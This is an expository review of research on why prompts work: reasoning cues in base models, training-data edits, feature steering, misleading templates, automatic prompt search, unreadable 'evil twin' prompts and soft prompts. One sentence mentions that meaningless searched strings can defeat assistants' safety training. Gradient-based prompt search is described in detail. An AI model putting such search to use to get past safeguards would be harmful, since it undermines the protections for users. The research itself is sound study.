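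A model asked directly whether a high town grows potatoes has never seen the two facts together. It may fall back on the share of all towns that grow potatoes, which is 0.45. If it writes down the climate first, it can use what it learned from each kind of document:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

This probability is correct if altitude affects crops only through climate. Prystawski and colleagues proved that when variables form a chain and the training data contains only neighboring variables together, estimating through the intermediate variables reduces bias. In their experiments with artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when the training data was local in this way.

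Kojima and colleagues' results on easier problems also suggest that writing out the steps matters. On two sets of one-step arithmetic problems, the phrase changed accuracy from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. If the phrase helped only by suggesting a more careful author, both scores should have risen clearly.

Reasoning step by step can also lead a model to continue past the right answer to a wrong one. One problem asked how much Adam spent on a ride after buying 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and having 4 left. The model worked out the right answer, 9 × 9 = 81 dollars, but then subtracted it from the 117 dollars that all the tickets had cost and answered 36.

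A short formula separates the two causes. Let *w* be the share of responses in which a model writes out its working without the phrase, *c*₁ its accuracy with working, and *c*₀ its accuracy without. If the phrase makes working certain and changes nothing else, then

gain = (1 − *w*) × (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

The first factor measures how much more often the phrase could make the model show its working, and the second measures how much the working improves the answer. A model that already shows its working every time gains nothing from the phrase, however much the working helps.

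### Two tokens compared with reinforcement learning

The most detailed study of such openings in base models is *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026). They fixed the first two tokens of a response, which they call a token cue, and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, which ended the prompt's last sentence, and the second was "Okay".

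The prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem "step by step". With that instruction alone, Olmo solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, and adding the two tokens raised this to 78%. Ai2 trained the comparison model in the last column from the same base model with reinforcement learning (RL), without supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Base model | Base model with the cue | After RL |
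|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AMC 23 (competition problems) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |

The RL model stayed ahead on the competition problems, so the opening doesn't account for all of RL's effect. But these two sets contain only 40 and 30 problems. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%, the same as after RL, and slightly lowered the programming score.

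Wang and colleagues found these cues without an answer key. They took the 20 openings that the model was most likely to write, used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most often. When they tested 500 openings against the correct answers, the cue chosen for Olmo scored within about one percentage point of the best.

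Without the cue, the base model could already solve 94% of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of 16 attempts. The cue raised this only to 95%, so it mainly made correct solutions more frequent.

In a smaller run with four responses per problem, the uncued score broke down by opening:

- 29% of the responses began with the full stop and blank line, and 71.6% of these were correct.
- 56% began with a full stop and a single line break, and 24.8% were correct.
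- 15% began in some other way, and 45.6% were correct.

The weighted average is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 = 41.5%, the model's overall score. This is the mixture formula with openings in place of sources. Forcing the blank line on every response raised the score to 76.6%, so its advantage wasn't only that it appeared more often with easy problems. In uncued responses, "Okay" followed the blank line 95% of the time. Forcing "Okay" without the blank line worked almost as well, though the model hardly ever started that way by itself.

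Reinforcement learning made the same opening more common, raising its probability from 0.14 to 0.65. To find out how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues let one model write the opening and the other continue. MATH-500 scores depended almost entirely on which model had written the opening:

| | Base model continues | RL model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model opens | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| RL model opens | 77.7 | 75.1 |

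### Different openings, different kinds of text

Other openings produced different kinds of response. Wang and colleagues measured the responses' accuracy and typical length, and counted how many contained phrases such as "let me check". They also compared the model's activations while writing each response with its activations for about 12,700 training documents. The last column shows which group of documents each opening made the activations more similar to.

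| Opening | Correct (%) | Median length (tokens) | Responses with checking phrases | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 41.5 | 740 | 49% | (baseline) |
| Blank line, "Okay" | 76.9 | 1,488 | 97% | Reasoning traces |
| Blank line, "To" | 56.7 | 368 | 5% | Mathematical exposition |
| Blank line, "Answer" | 17.2 | 5 | 1% | Short questions and answers |
| Line break, "Problem" | 6.3 | 722 | 16% | "Meta-reasoning" |

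The evidence view predicts that an opening changes the whole manner of the text. After "Okay", the model deliberated and corrected itself, whereas after "To" it explained the solution like a textbook. The similarity of the activations is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that those documents caused the behavior.

The "Problem" opening separates the two causes of the phrase's success. In the published example, the model restated the task, described an approach and listed three steps, but never carried them out. It produced a document about solving the problem, with no intermediate results for a later step to use.

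Length alone doesn't explain the gains either. The cue increased the average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to responses about twice as long as the cued ones and scored below the uncued model. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, the cued ones were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Taking the most common answer from several uncued responses required nine samples, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single cued response. Openings made of random tokens scored between 27% and 47%.

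The position of the cue also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% correct answers. Inserting it at the start of the third or a later paragraph gave only 23% to 30%, less than the 38% the model scored in that test without it. One word can establish the kind of text at the beginning, but it has less influence later, when there is more text before it. That doesn't explain why a late "Okay" made the results worse than no cue.

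### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

Olmo's mid-training data contains about 149,000 reasoning traces written by other language models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated part of the mid-training to test whether the word gets its effect from opening so many of these traces.

They started each run from the same saved state of Olmo-3-7B and trained it on ten billion tokens, in the same order. One run used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third also used "chicken" for "okay", but gave "Okay" a new role: in a set of short question-and-answer documents, they changed the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs to "Okay,". These are the resulting MATH-500 scores, with each word placed after the blank line:

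| Opening | Original data | "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | "Okay" also placed before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

With the original data, a response that began with "Chicken" tended to turn into a story about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, the same opening led to "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and a correct solution. The word kept its ordinary meaning elsewhere, as the edited model still continued "A chicken is a" with "bird".

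In the third run, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt. Asked to factor an expression, it wrote "Okay, what is the first step to solve the equation" and then answered that.

The scores are low because the runs were short. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first replacement on the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, the "Chicken" opening reached 76.9%, versus 18.2% for the unedited model. The edits also raised accuracy without any fixed opening. This rise is unexplained, but it may be because the edited models began more of their responses as solutions. Similar edits worked with "duck" in place of "alright", and with another model, SmolLM3-3B.

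An instruction can get its effect in the same way. In another run, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training data. They then put one of two instructions in the prompt, without fixing the start of the response.

| Instruction in the prompt | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 |

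The new phrase is the name of a children's game and doesn't describe a way of solving problems, so its effect must come from the text around it in training. This counts against the simple view that a model reasons because it understands the words "step by step" as an instruction. Meaning could still matter, since the edit put the new phrase in the same contexts from which the model had learned to use the old one.

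### Is a learned association evidence about a source?

Wang and colleagues compare their edits to Ivan Pavlov's experiments, which taught dogs to salivate at a sound by repeatedly pairing it with food. A critic of the evidence view could argue that a token triggers a behavior only because the two occurred together, and that the model doesn't infer anything about a document.

For a text predictor, a conditioned response and an inference about the source of the text overlap. After the edit, "Chicken," at the start of a paragraph was common in reasoning traces and rare in ordinary prose, so a reader of the edited data would also have expected deliberation to follow. The chicken result can therefore show where the effect comes from, but it can't be used to tell which description is right.

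"Hmm" opened just 13 of the roughly 149,000 traces, but using it as the opening gave 30.4% with the original data, almost as much as "Okay". How often each word starts a trace would not predict this, but a likelihood ratio could, because it also depends on how rarely the word opens other documents. Suppose "Hmm" opens one trace in 11,000 and one in a million other documents (the second figure is invented). It then favors traces by a factor of about 90, compared with 80 for a word that opens 80% of traces and 1% of other documents. The model may also have learned about "Hmm" from its use inside traces or from pretraining. Wang and colleagues did not count how often the words occur in other documents, so nobody knows whether the size of the effects matches the ratios.

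The effect of a word also depends on what comes before it. SmolLM3's training traces begin with a special marker. After the edit that placed "Okay" before questions, "Okay" after a blank line lowered the model's score to 2.4%, but "Okay" after the marker still gave 25.0%. A sensible reader would also treat the word differently in the two places. A conditioned response can depend on context too, but the more of the context it depends on, the less it differs from an inference about what kind of text this is.

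"Okay" also still led to reasoning when it was absent from the mid-training data. In the second run, the word appeared nowhere in that data, and the model's probability of writing it after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. When the word was forced, the model still reasoned after it, so new data can make an opening rare without changing how the model continues from it. Wang and colleagues note that the cue had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had probably learned from ordinary documents that people who write "Okay, so" are about to think something through.

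If the cue is evidence about who wrote the text, in Olmo's case it often points to another language model, because the reasoning traces it was trained on came from systems such as QwQ and Gemini. The documents behind "Let's think step by step" in 2022 were probably mostly human explanations, whereas "Okay" in 2026 leads the model to write like one trained to reason.

### Triggering reasoning inside the network

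Researchers can also trigger step-by-step reasoning without changing any text. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal signal that a request for such reasoning activates. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features when the model was asked to reason and when it was asked for a direct answer, then tested the features that differed most.

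Raising one such feature, only while the model produced its first token, was enough to change the whole response. The prompts in the first two columns both asked for a direct answer to GSM8K problems:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature raised | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
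| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

For the two Llama models, the written reasoning was also much shorter than after a step-by-step request. For the Qwen models, raising the feature's activation could override a prompt marker meant to turn reasoning off.

The feature doesn't seem to track whether text looks like a worked solution. When He and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to restate each problem with words like "First" and "Next" but without calculating anything, the feature was less active than when they asked for a direct answer. Requests such as "Solve carefully", which don't mention steps, activated it strongly.

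In the opposite experiment, suppressing 25 related features in Qwen3-4B while it answered step-by-step requests lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the average response grew from 421 to 479 tokens. This is further evidence that the working isn't useful because of its length. It's weaker evidence that the features control a switch into reasoning, because suppressing so many throughout the response may have damaged the model's arithmetic in other ways.

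These findings fit the starting-condition view because the intervention changes the network's state without adding evidence to the prompt. They are also compatible with the evidence view if the feature represents an expectation that worked steps come next. Strengthening the feature would then resemble changing the prior, which is how steering behaved in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. But He and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so nobody has shown that "Okay" acts on a base model through the same features.

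### How much the phrase still adds

Many assistants now write out their working even when no one suggests it. The phrase therefore helps less, as the formula for its gain implies, and the gain is hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers. In 16 of them, the models were free to reason in their "direct" answers.

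In their own experiments, they obtained direct answers either by asking for the final answer without any working, or by writing the beginning of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 tokens. When they used only the request, 29 instruction-tuned models wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of the problems in GSM8K and MATH-500. About two thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step. When the prompt had no instruction about working, nearly every answer to a GSM8K problem was long.

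The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, "Let's think step by step" improved its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested ones. The model had written long answers to 79% of the problems despite the request, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. Written working still improved accuracy, but the model produced most of it without the phrase.

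Ariel and colleagues also compared answers to the MATH-500 problems on which a model had written a long answer against instructions. Across the 29 models, 38.0% of these long answers were correct. On the same problems, the models got 17.7% right when they had to answer immediately and 46.9% right with the phrase. The 29.2-point difference between those two conditions roughly measures how much writing out the working helps on such problems. It may be somewhat too large, because starting a model's answer and cutting it short can disturb the model in other ways. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the phrase hardly helped, with a median gain of 0.7 points.

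Format still influences these models, which is consistent with the evidence view. Putting five examples with bare answers in the prompt cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

Wang and colleagues also found that their cue helped less after post-training. On MATH-500, it added 1.6 points for Olmo's assistant version and nothing for the version trained to reason at length. It added about 6 points for the post-trained Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off and nothing with it on.

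How much an opening helps a base model depends heavily on the model's training data. Even after four worked examples, the cue raised Olmo-3-7B from 38.8% to 67.5%, and "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 52.3% to 83.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers included question-answer pairs in its pretraining data, already wrote solutions unprompted and scored 63.3%. The best opening added only about 3 points, and the one with "Okay" lowered the score slightly. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy stayed at or below 2% without examples, and with four examples "Okay" lowered it from 18.7% to 15.3%.

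## Prompts found by search, learned as vectors, or without meaning to people

The word "chicken" became a cue for reasoning because researchers edited the training data. Other prompts work even though their wording has no apparent connection with the task and nobody added them to the training data. They count against the instruction view, because under that view a message with the wrong meaning, or no meaning, should not get the right result. Some also challenge the evidence view, because no document contains anything like them.

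### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested how much the meaning of an instruction matters. The task was to decide whether one short text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They wrote more than 30 templates, each combining the two texts with different wording.

| Type of template | Example of the added text |
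|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

Most of the models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 labeled examples, while GPT-3 got 16 examples in its prompt. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones. For GPT-3, misleading templates also worked about as well, and only the null templates did worse. Most of the other models lost accuracy with at least one kind of misleading template.

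With no examples in the prompt, only T0++, a model trained on instructions for many other tasks, did reliably better with instructive templates than with every other type. But it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that followed this template would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%.

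The answer words mattered much more than the template. With 32 examples and a good template, the small model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the hypothesis followed than when "no" meant that. A smaller version of T0 learned faster from an absurd question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a sensible one answered with "cat" or "dog".

The evidence view can explain many of these results, which are hard to explain on the instruction view. The template about bonito flakes still puts the hypothesis in quotation marks and ends with a question mark, and the examples show that "yes" or "no" comes next. Together, these suggest a page of yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect in irrelevant templates, and the null templates had no such clues. Irrelevant phrases did not help with Kojima's arithmetic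 problems, where the prompt contained no examples to identify the task.

The results from models whose parameters changed are weaker evidence about prompting, because the template is the same in every training example and a model can learn to disregard it. GPT-3's result doesn't have this problem.

People can also disregard an irrelevant instruction. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* gave human participants the same kinds of template, and the participants, like the models, did well with irrelevant ones. But the participants followed the misleading instructions, while the models often did not. The results with misleading templates are therefore stronger evidence against the instruction view than the results with irrelevant ones.

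### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Some changes to a prompt affect the result without changing the prompt's meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout: the separator after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options. The instruction, the examples and their order stayed the same. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, mostly with base models.

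The median difference between the best and the worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. For a fifth of the tasks, the difference was at least 15 points in every test with a Llama-2 model. The largest was 76 points, with Llama-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. The scoring compared only the probabilities of the valid answers, so these differences can't come from models failing to answer. The differences were larger when Sclar and colleagues scored the text the models wrote.

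Layout can be evidence about the type of document, as the results with different templates for Qwen2.5-Math suggested. But Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the layouts that suited one model and those that suited another, so much of the effect, like that of the order of examples, seems to be specific to the individual model. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the result would reverse, also by at least 2 points, with a different layout.

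### How a program searches for a prompt

If small changes matter this much, it makes sense to let a program look for good prompts. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. The same method works for models that continue text. It goes as follows:

1. The program adds a few placeholder tokens to each input, such as a film review, and puts a blank after them for the answer.
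2. Using a batch of labeled examples, it computes the gradient for one placeholder. The gradient gives the direction in which the placeholder's vector would have to change to raise the probability of the correct answers fastest.
3. It estimates how much each word in the vocabulary would help in that position.
4. It tries out the 10 to 100 most promising words and keeps the best one.
5. It repeats this many times, then chooses the prompt that did best on a separate set of examples.

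The estimate in step 3 is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

estimate for word w = (vector of w) · (gradient of log p(correct answer | prompt))

It is only approximate, but it saves the program from running the model once for every word in the vocabulary.

For film reviews, the best prompt found by search for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the handwritten prompt "this movie was". In a test of factual knowledge, 43.3% of BERT's answers were right with prompts found by search, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts.

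Some of the words the search found make sense as evidence. The prompt for the position an athlete plays contained "striker", "baseman" and "defensive", which narrow the possible answers more than the handwritten "plays in" and "position". The search also had an advantage over the handwritten prompts because it could use up to 1,000 known facts for each type of question. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and the correct answers in the training data out of the prompts, but the search could still find words that make common answers more likely.

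*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts, which doesn't require the target model's gradients. A small network generates a prompt one token at a time, the target model uses it, and the network gets a reward based on the result. With 16 training examples per class, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% on seven classification tests. Handwritten prompts averaged 68.6% and AutoPrompt 56.7%, so AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts seems to depend on having more data.

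Deng and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 change the sentiment of a review, and one they found was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When they restricted the search to fluent text, they found prompts such as "I love my life (", and the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

A search can find a nonsense prompt that beats every fluent one even if nonsense is no better in general, because far more strings are nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are fluent. The best of all these strings will usually beat the best fluent one. Even if only one string in a billion happened to push a model towards the right answers, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ such strings to find.

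Researchers have also found strings without apparent meaning that defeat the safety training of assistants.

### The Star Trek prompt

The best-known odd prompt is readable and has a Star Trek setting. It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, in which Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three chat models write and select their own prompts using school math problems from GSM8K. The prompt, written by Llama-2-70B, scored highest. It was a request for a course through turbulence to the source of an anomaly, and the answer began as a captain's log entry.

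With this prompt, the model solved 66% of the 50 problems used to select the prompt, but only 52% of 50 other problems. With no such message, it solved 60% of those other problems. The difference between 26 and 30 correct answers could easily be due to chance.

The best of 60 handwritten messages, which combined phrases such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", had the opposite pattern. It scored 68% on the second set of problems, which Battle and Gollapudi had used to select it, and 44% on the first. Each prompt scored higher than the other on the problems used to select it, so these results are not evidence that a Star Trek setting improves a model's arithmetic.

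Newer methods also have language models write the candidate prompts. In GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, a model uses records of earlier attempts to revise the instructions in plain language. The resulting prompts are readable, so whether a search produces nonsense depends largely on which changes it can make.

### Unreadable prompts that imitate readable ones

A searched prompt can also reproduce the effect of a particular readable prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, sampled 100 responses to a prompt such as "Describe the star formation process." They then searched for another prompt that made these responses as probable as possible. To compare the two prompts, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses to the original prompt, of

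log p(response | original prompt) − log p(response | new prompt)

The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. For the star formation prompt, the search found a string that begins with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the 100 responses, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response was about 80 times less probable after the unreadable string than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios are for whole responses, so small differences at each token add up.

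The search usually needed a readable starting point to do this well. When it started from GPT-4's guess, the result was closer to the original than the guess was for 92% of the prompts. When it started from arbitrary tokens, that share fell to 54%. Many of the unreadable prompts contain important words from the originals. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "aerate soil", and another keeps most of a phrase about a data model for a driver. These experiments used Vicuna-7B, an assistant model.

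Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such strings mainly in base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. One passage ended with a film critic's name, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and the model continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The prompt found by search looked like nonsense, but it contained the word "critics" and also ended with a quotation mark.

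With Pythia-6.9B, they found four kinds of token in these prompts:

- The last token was nearly always essential. It usually formed a natural sequence with the start of the continuation, about as common in the training data as sequences in ordinary text.
- Other tokens had no effect on the continuation. About three quarters of the prompts still worked after the removal of at least one token.
- Key tokens had few substitutes, and these tended to be related in meaning. For example, "Iran" could replace "Tehran".
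- Fillers had many substitutes with unrelated meanings, but the continuation changed if they were missing altogether.

Some replacements changed the continuation predictably. For example, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" made it describe the face's color instead of the mushroom's.

The original Wikipedia passages behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving a list of words that is hard to read. An unreadable prompt may therefore contain the same few clues that a model relies on in ordinary text.

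The last token and the key tokens fit the evidence view well, but the fillers don't. If dozens of unrelated words can replace a filler with the same effect, the filler is very weak evidence about the source, yet removing it changes the output. Perhaps a filler works by moving the other tokens to different positions, which would fit the starting-condition view.

Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a single token with an unknown-word marker usually changed the output more in unreadable prompts than in natural ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that some tokens have no effect, but they checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same, while Melamed and colleagues measured any change in the probabilities of the responses. Both findings can be true because a token can affect the probabilities without changing which continuation is most likely.

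### Scrambled text that models can still use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, applied a similar search to whole statements and math problems. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted exclamation marks, and then changed tokens one at a time to make it easier for two models to reconstruct the original. The resulting texts look like a mix of misplaced words, code and word fragments.

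They then asked other models ordinary questions about the scrambled texts. Some texts described invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. These are the average percentages of correct answers for five models that had played no part in the search:

| Type of question | Original text | Shuffled text | Searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Easy math problems | 88 | 27 | 54 |

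Base models could use the scrambled texts too. With eight normally written examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B solved 38% of the scrambled math problems and 71% of the originals. Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%.

The strings that Duan and colleagues call unnatural languages are more like damaged copies of the original text. They keep many of its words, and the method worked much worse when the researchers excluded those words. The web contains badly scanned pages and text with encoding errors, so a model can learn to predict the rest of a damaged page from the words that survive. But the texts found by search worked much better than shuffled ones, so the search must have added something, perhaps by restoring some useful word order.

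### Soft prompts

Before a network processes text, it converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that training produces directly, without requiring any of them to match a word. If e(x₁), …, e(xₙ) are the vectors for the input text, the model receives

v₁, …, vₖ, e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)

Training adjusts v₁ to vₖ to minimize the loss on labeled examples,

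−Σ log p(correct output | v₁, …, vₖ, input)

while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Vectors can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works and there is no need to try out words.

Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced a version called prefix-tuning in 2021, in which every layer of the network gets its own trained vectors. When used with GPT-2 to describe tables of data, it did about as well as fine-tuning but trained only about 0.1% as many parameters. The same year, Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant at Google showed that vectors at the input alone can be enough. This method did much worse than fine-tuning with small T5 models, but about as well with the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. A soft prompt of five vectors for that model has only 20,480 numbers.

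Daniel Khashabi and colleagues showed that interpreting a soft prompt by finding the word whose embedding is closest to each vector can be misleading. They trained soft prompts to solve one task while a penalty kept the vectors close to the words of an unrelated text, such as the description of a different task. The nearest words could therefore be clear instructions for the wrong task, yet these prompts performed within about 2% of the best soft prompts of the same length.

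Luke Bailey and colleagues reported in 2023 that soft prompts usually lie in regions of the embedding space away from natural language, so the word nearest to a learned vector may not be close to it. Even a small distance can matter, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers and later layers can amplify small differences in many of them.

Soft prompts pose a more basic problem for the evidence view than unusual wording does. They are vectors that match no token, so no source produces them, and the likelihood in Bayes' rule is undefined. It may be better to think of a soft prompt as a few extra parameters at the input, a possibility Webson and Pavlick also raise.

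### What a soft prompt cannot make a model do

Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi (2023) derived a limit on prefix-tuning from the way attention works. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Suppose the weights for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a trained vector in front of them takes half of the total weight, the others become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice the weight of the second. If *a* is the share that the trained vector takes, then

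new output = *a* × (the trained vector's contribution) + (1 − *a*) × (old output)

The prefix can push the output in a certain direction, but it can't make the head attend more to the third token than to the first.

In one of their experiments, a small network had learned to sort numbers in ascending order, and prefix-tuning could not make it sort them in descending order. When a network had learned several tasks, including both kinds of sorting, a prefix could select one of those tasks. This resembles Reynolds and McDonell's claim that examples mainly locate a task the model already knows.

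The limit is strict only for a single layer with a given input. In a deeper network, the shifted output of one layer is the input of the next, where it can change the attention weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in 2024 that a transformer with suitably constructed parameters can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. Whether a particular model can learn a new task from a soft prompt therefore depends on what the model already learned in training.

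### Do these prompts put the model in a familiar state?

A defender of the evidence view could reply that an unreadable prompt works because the network processes it like familiar text, reaching the same internal state as it would from a meaningful prompt. If so, the network's activations should be similar for both prompts.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, recorded which units were active in two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, when the models were prompted to complete facts, such as the continent to which an island belongs. They compared the activations for handwritten prompts, strings found with AutoPrompt, and soft prompts.

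On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same kind but 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Among prompts of the same kind, those with more similar activations agreed more often in their answers, but this correlation almost disappeared between prompts of different kinds. The units typical of handwritten prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, while those typical of soft prompts responded to punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters.

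These results count against the reply, at least for small models. But two prompts could activate mostly different units and still share the few that determine the answer. The overlap between different kinds of prompt also tended to be higher in the larger model.

Duan and colleagues found some support for the reply. In the examples they present, the model's internal representation of a scrambled text became more like that of the original as the model processed a question about it. When they translated the activations back into words, parts of the text appeared in a more natural order. But their scrambled texts contain many of the original words, which makes similar representations much more likely.

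Another reply is that even nonsense can be evidence, since a string can be improbable under every source but still more probable under one than the others. Melamed and colleagues mention an example from the image generator DALL-E 2. The made-up words "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière pointed out that the words resemble Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

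This may be right for strings with recognizable parts. But after a string that never occurs in the training data, a network's probabilities depend on how it generalizes, and a search picks out the strings with the most extreme effects. Those effects still depend on training. When Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on networks with random parameters, the resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases.

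### Familiar wording and transfer between models

If prompts work by leading a model to familiar kinds of text, familiar wording should help. In 2022, Hila Gonen and colleagues found that among readable prompts for the same task, those with lower perplexity tended to give better results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model, so low perplexity means familiar wording.

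The prompts that Kervadec and colleagues tested on OPT-1.3b show the opposite pattern:

| Prompt | Correct answers (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 28.8 | 400 |
| Found by search | 46.1 | 30,300 |
| Soft prompt | 58.0 | not defined |

Both findings can be true. The search and the soft-prompt training could learn from up to 1,000 labeled facts for each type of question, while the handwritten prompts could not. One prompt the search found for questions about continents even contained the word "Antarctica", a possible answer. Gonen's result applies to prompts that nobody has optimized on such data, and for those prompts it is what the evidence view predicts.

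Another test is whether prompts found with one model work in others. Models trained on similar text should respond similarly to the same evidence, while a prompt that relies on a quirk of one network should rarely work in another. Deng and colleagues found that their strings often kept much of their effect in other models, even between RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues text. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 unreadable prompts found with Vicuna-7B to other assistants and had GPT-4 grade the responses. Vicuna-7B itself got the top grade for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. These strings can't rely purely on quirks of Vicuna, although assistants may just be good at interpreting garbled requests.

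Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which the searched prompts that transferred best between models contained more English words and depended less on word order. This suggests that the meaningful words carry over, while the rest of the prompt is more specific to each model. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that prompts may also transfer because most models share the transformer architecture and much of their web data, and so may respond to unnatural text in similar ways.

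Studies disagree about whether prompts transfer better from small models to large ones or from large to small. Deng and colleagues report that prompts found with small models worked well in larger ones, while prompts from large models often failed in smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse in the Pythia family, even though all these models had seen the same data in the same order. The disagreement may be partly due to what they measured: Deng and colleagues measured accuracy on a task, while Melamed and colleagues measured how closely a prompt reproduced a whole distribution of responses.

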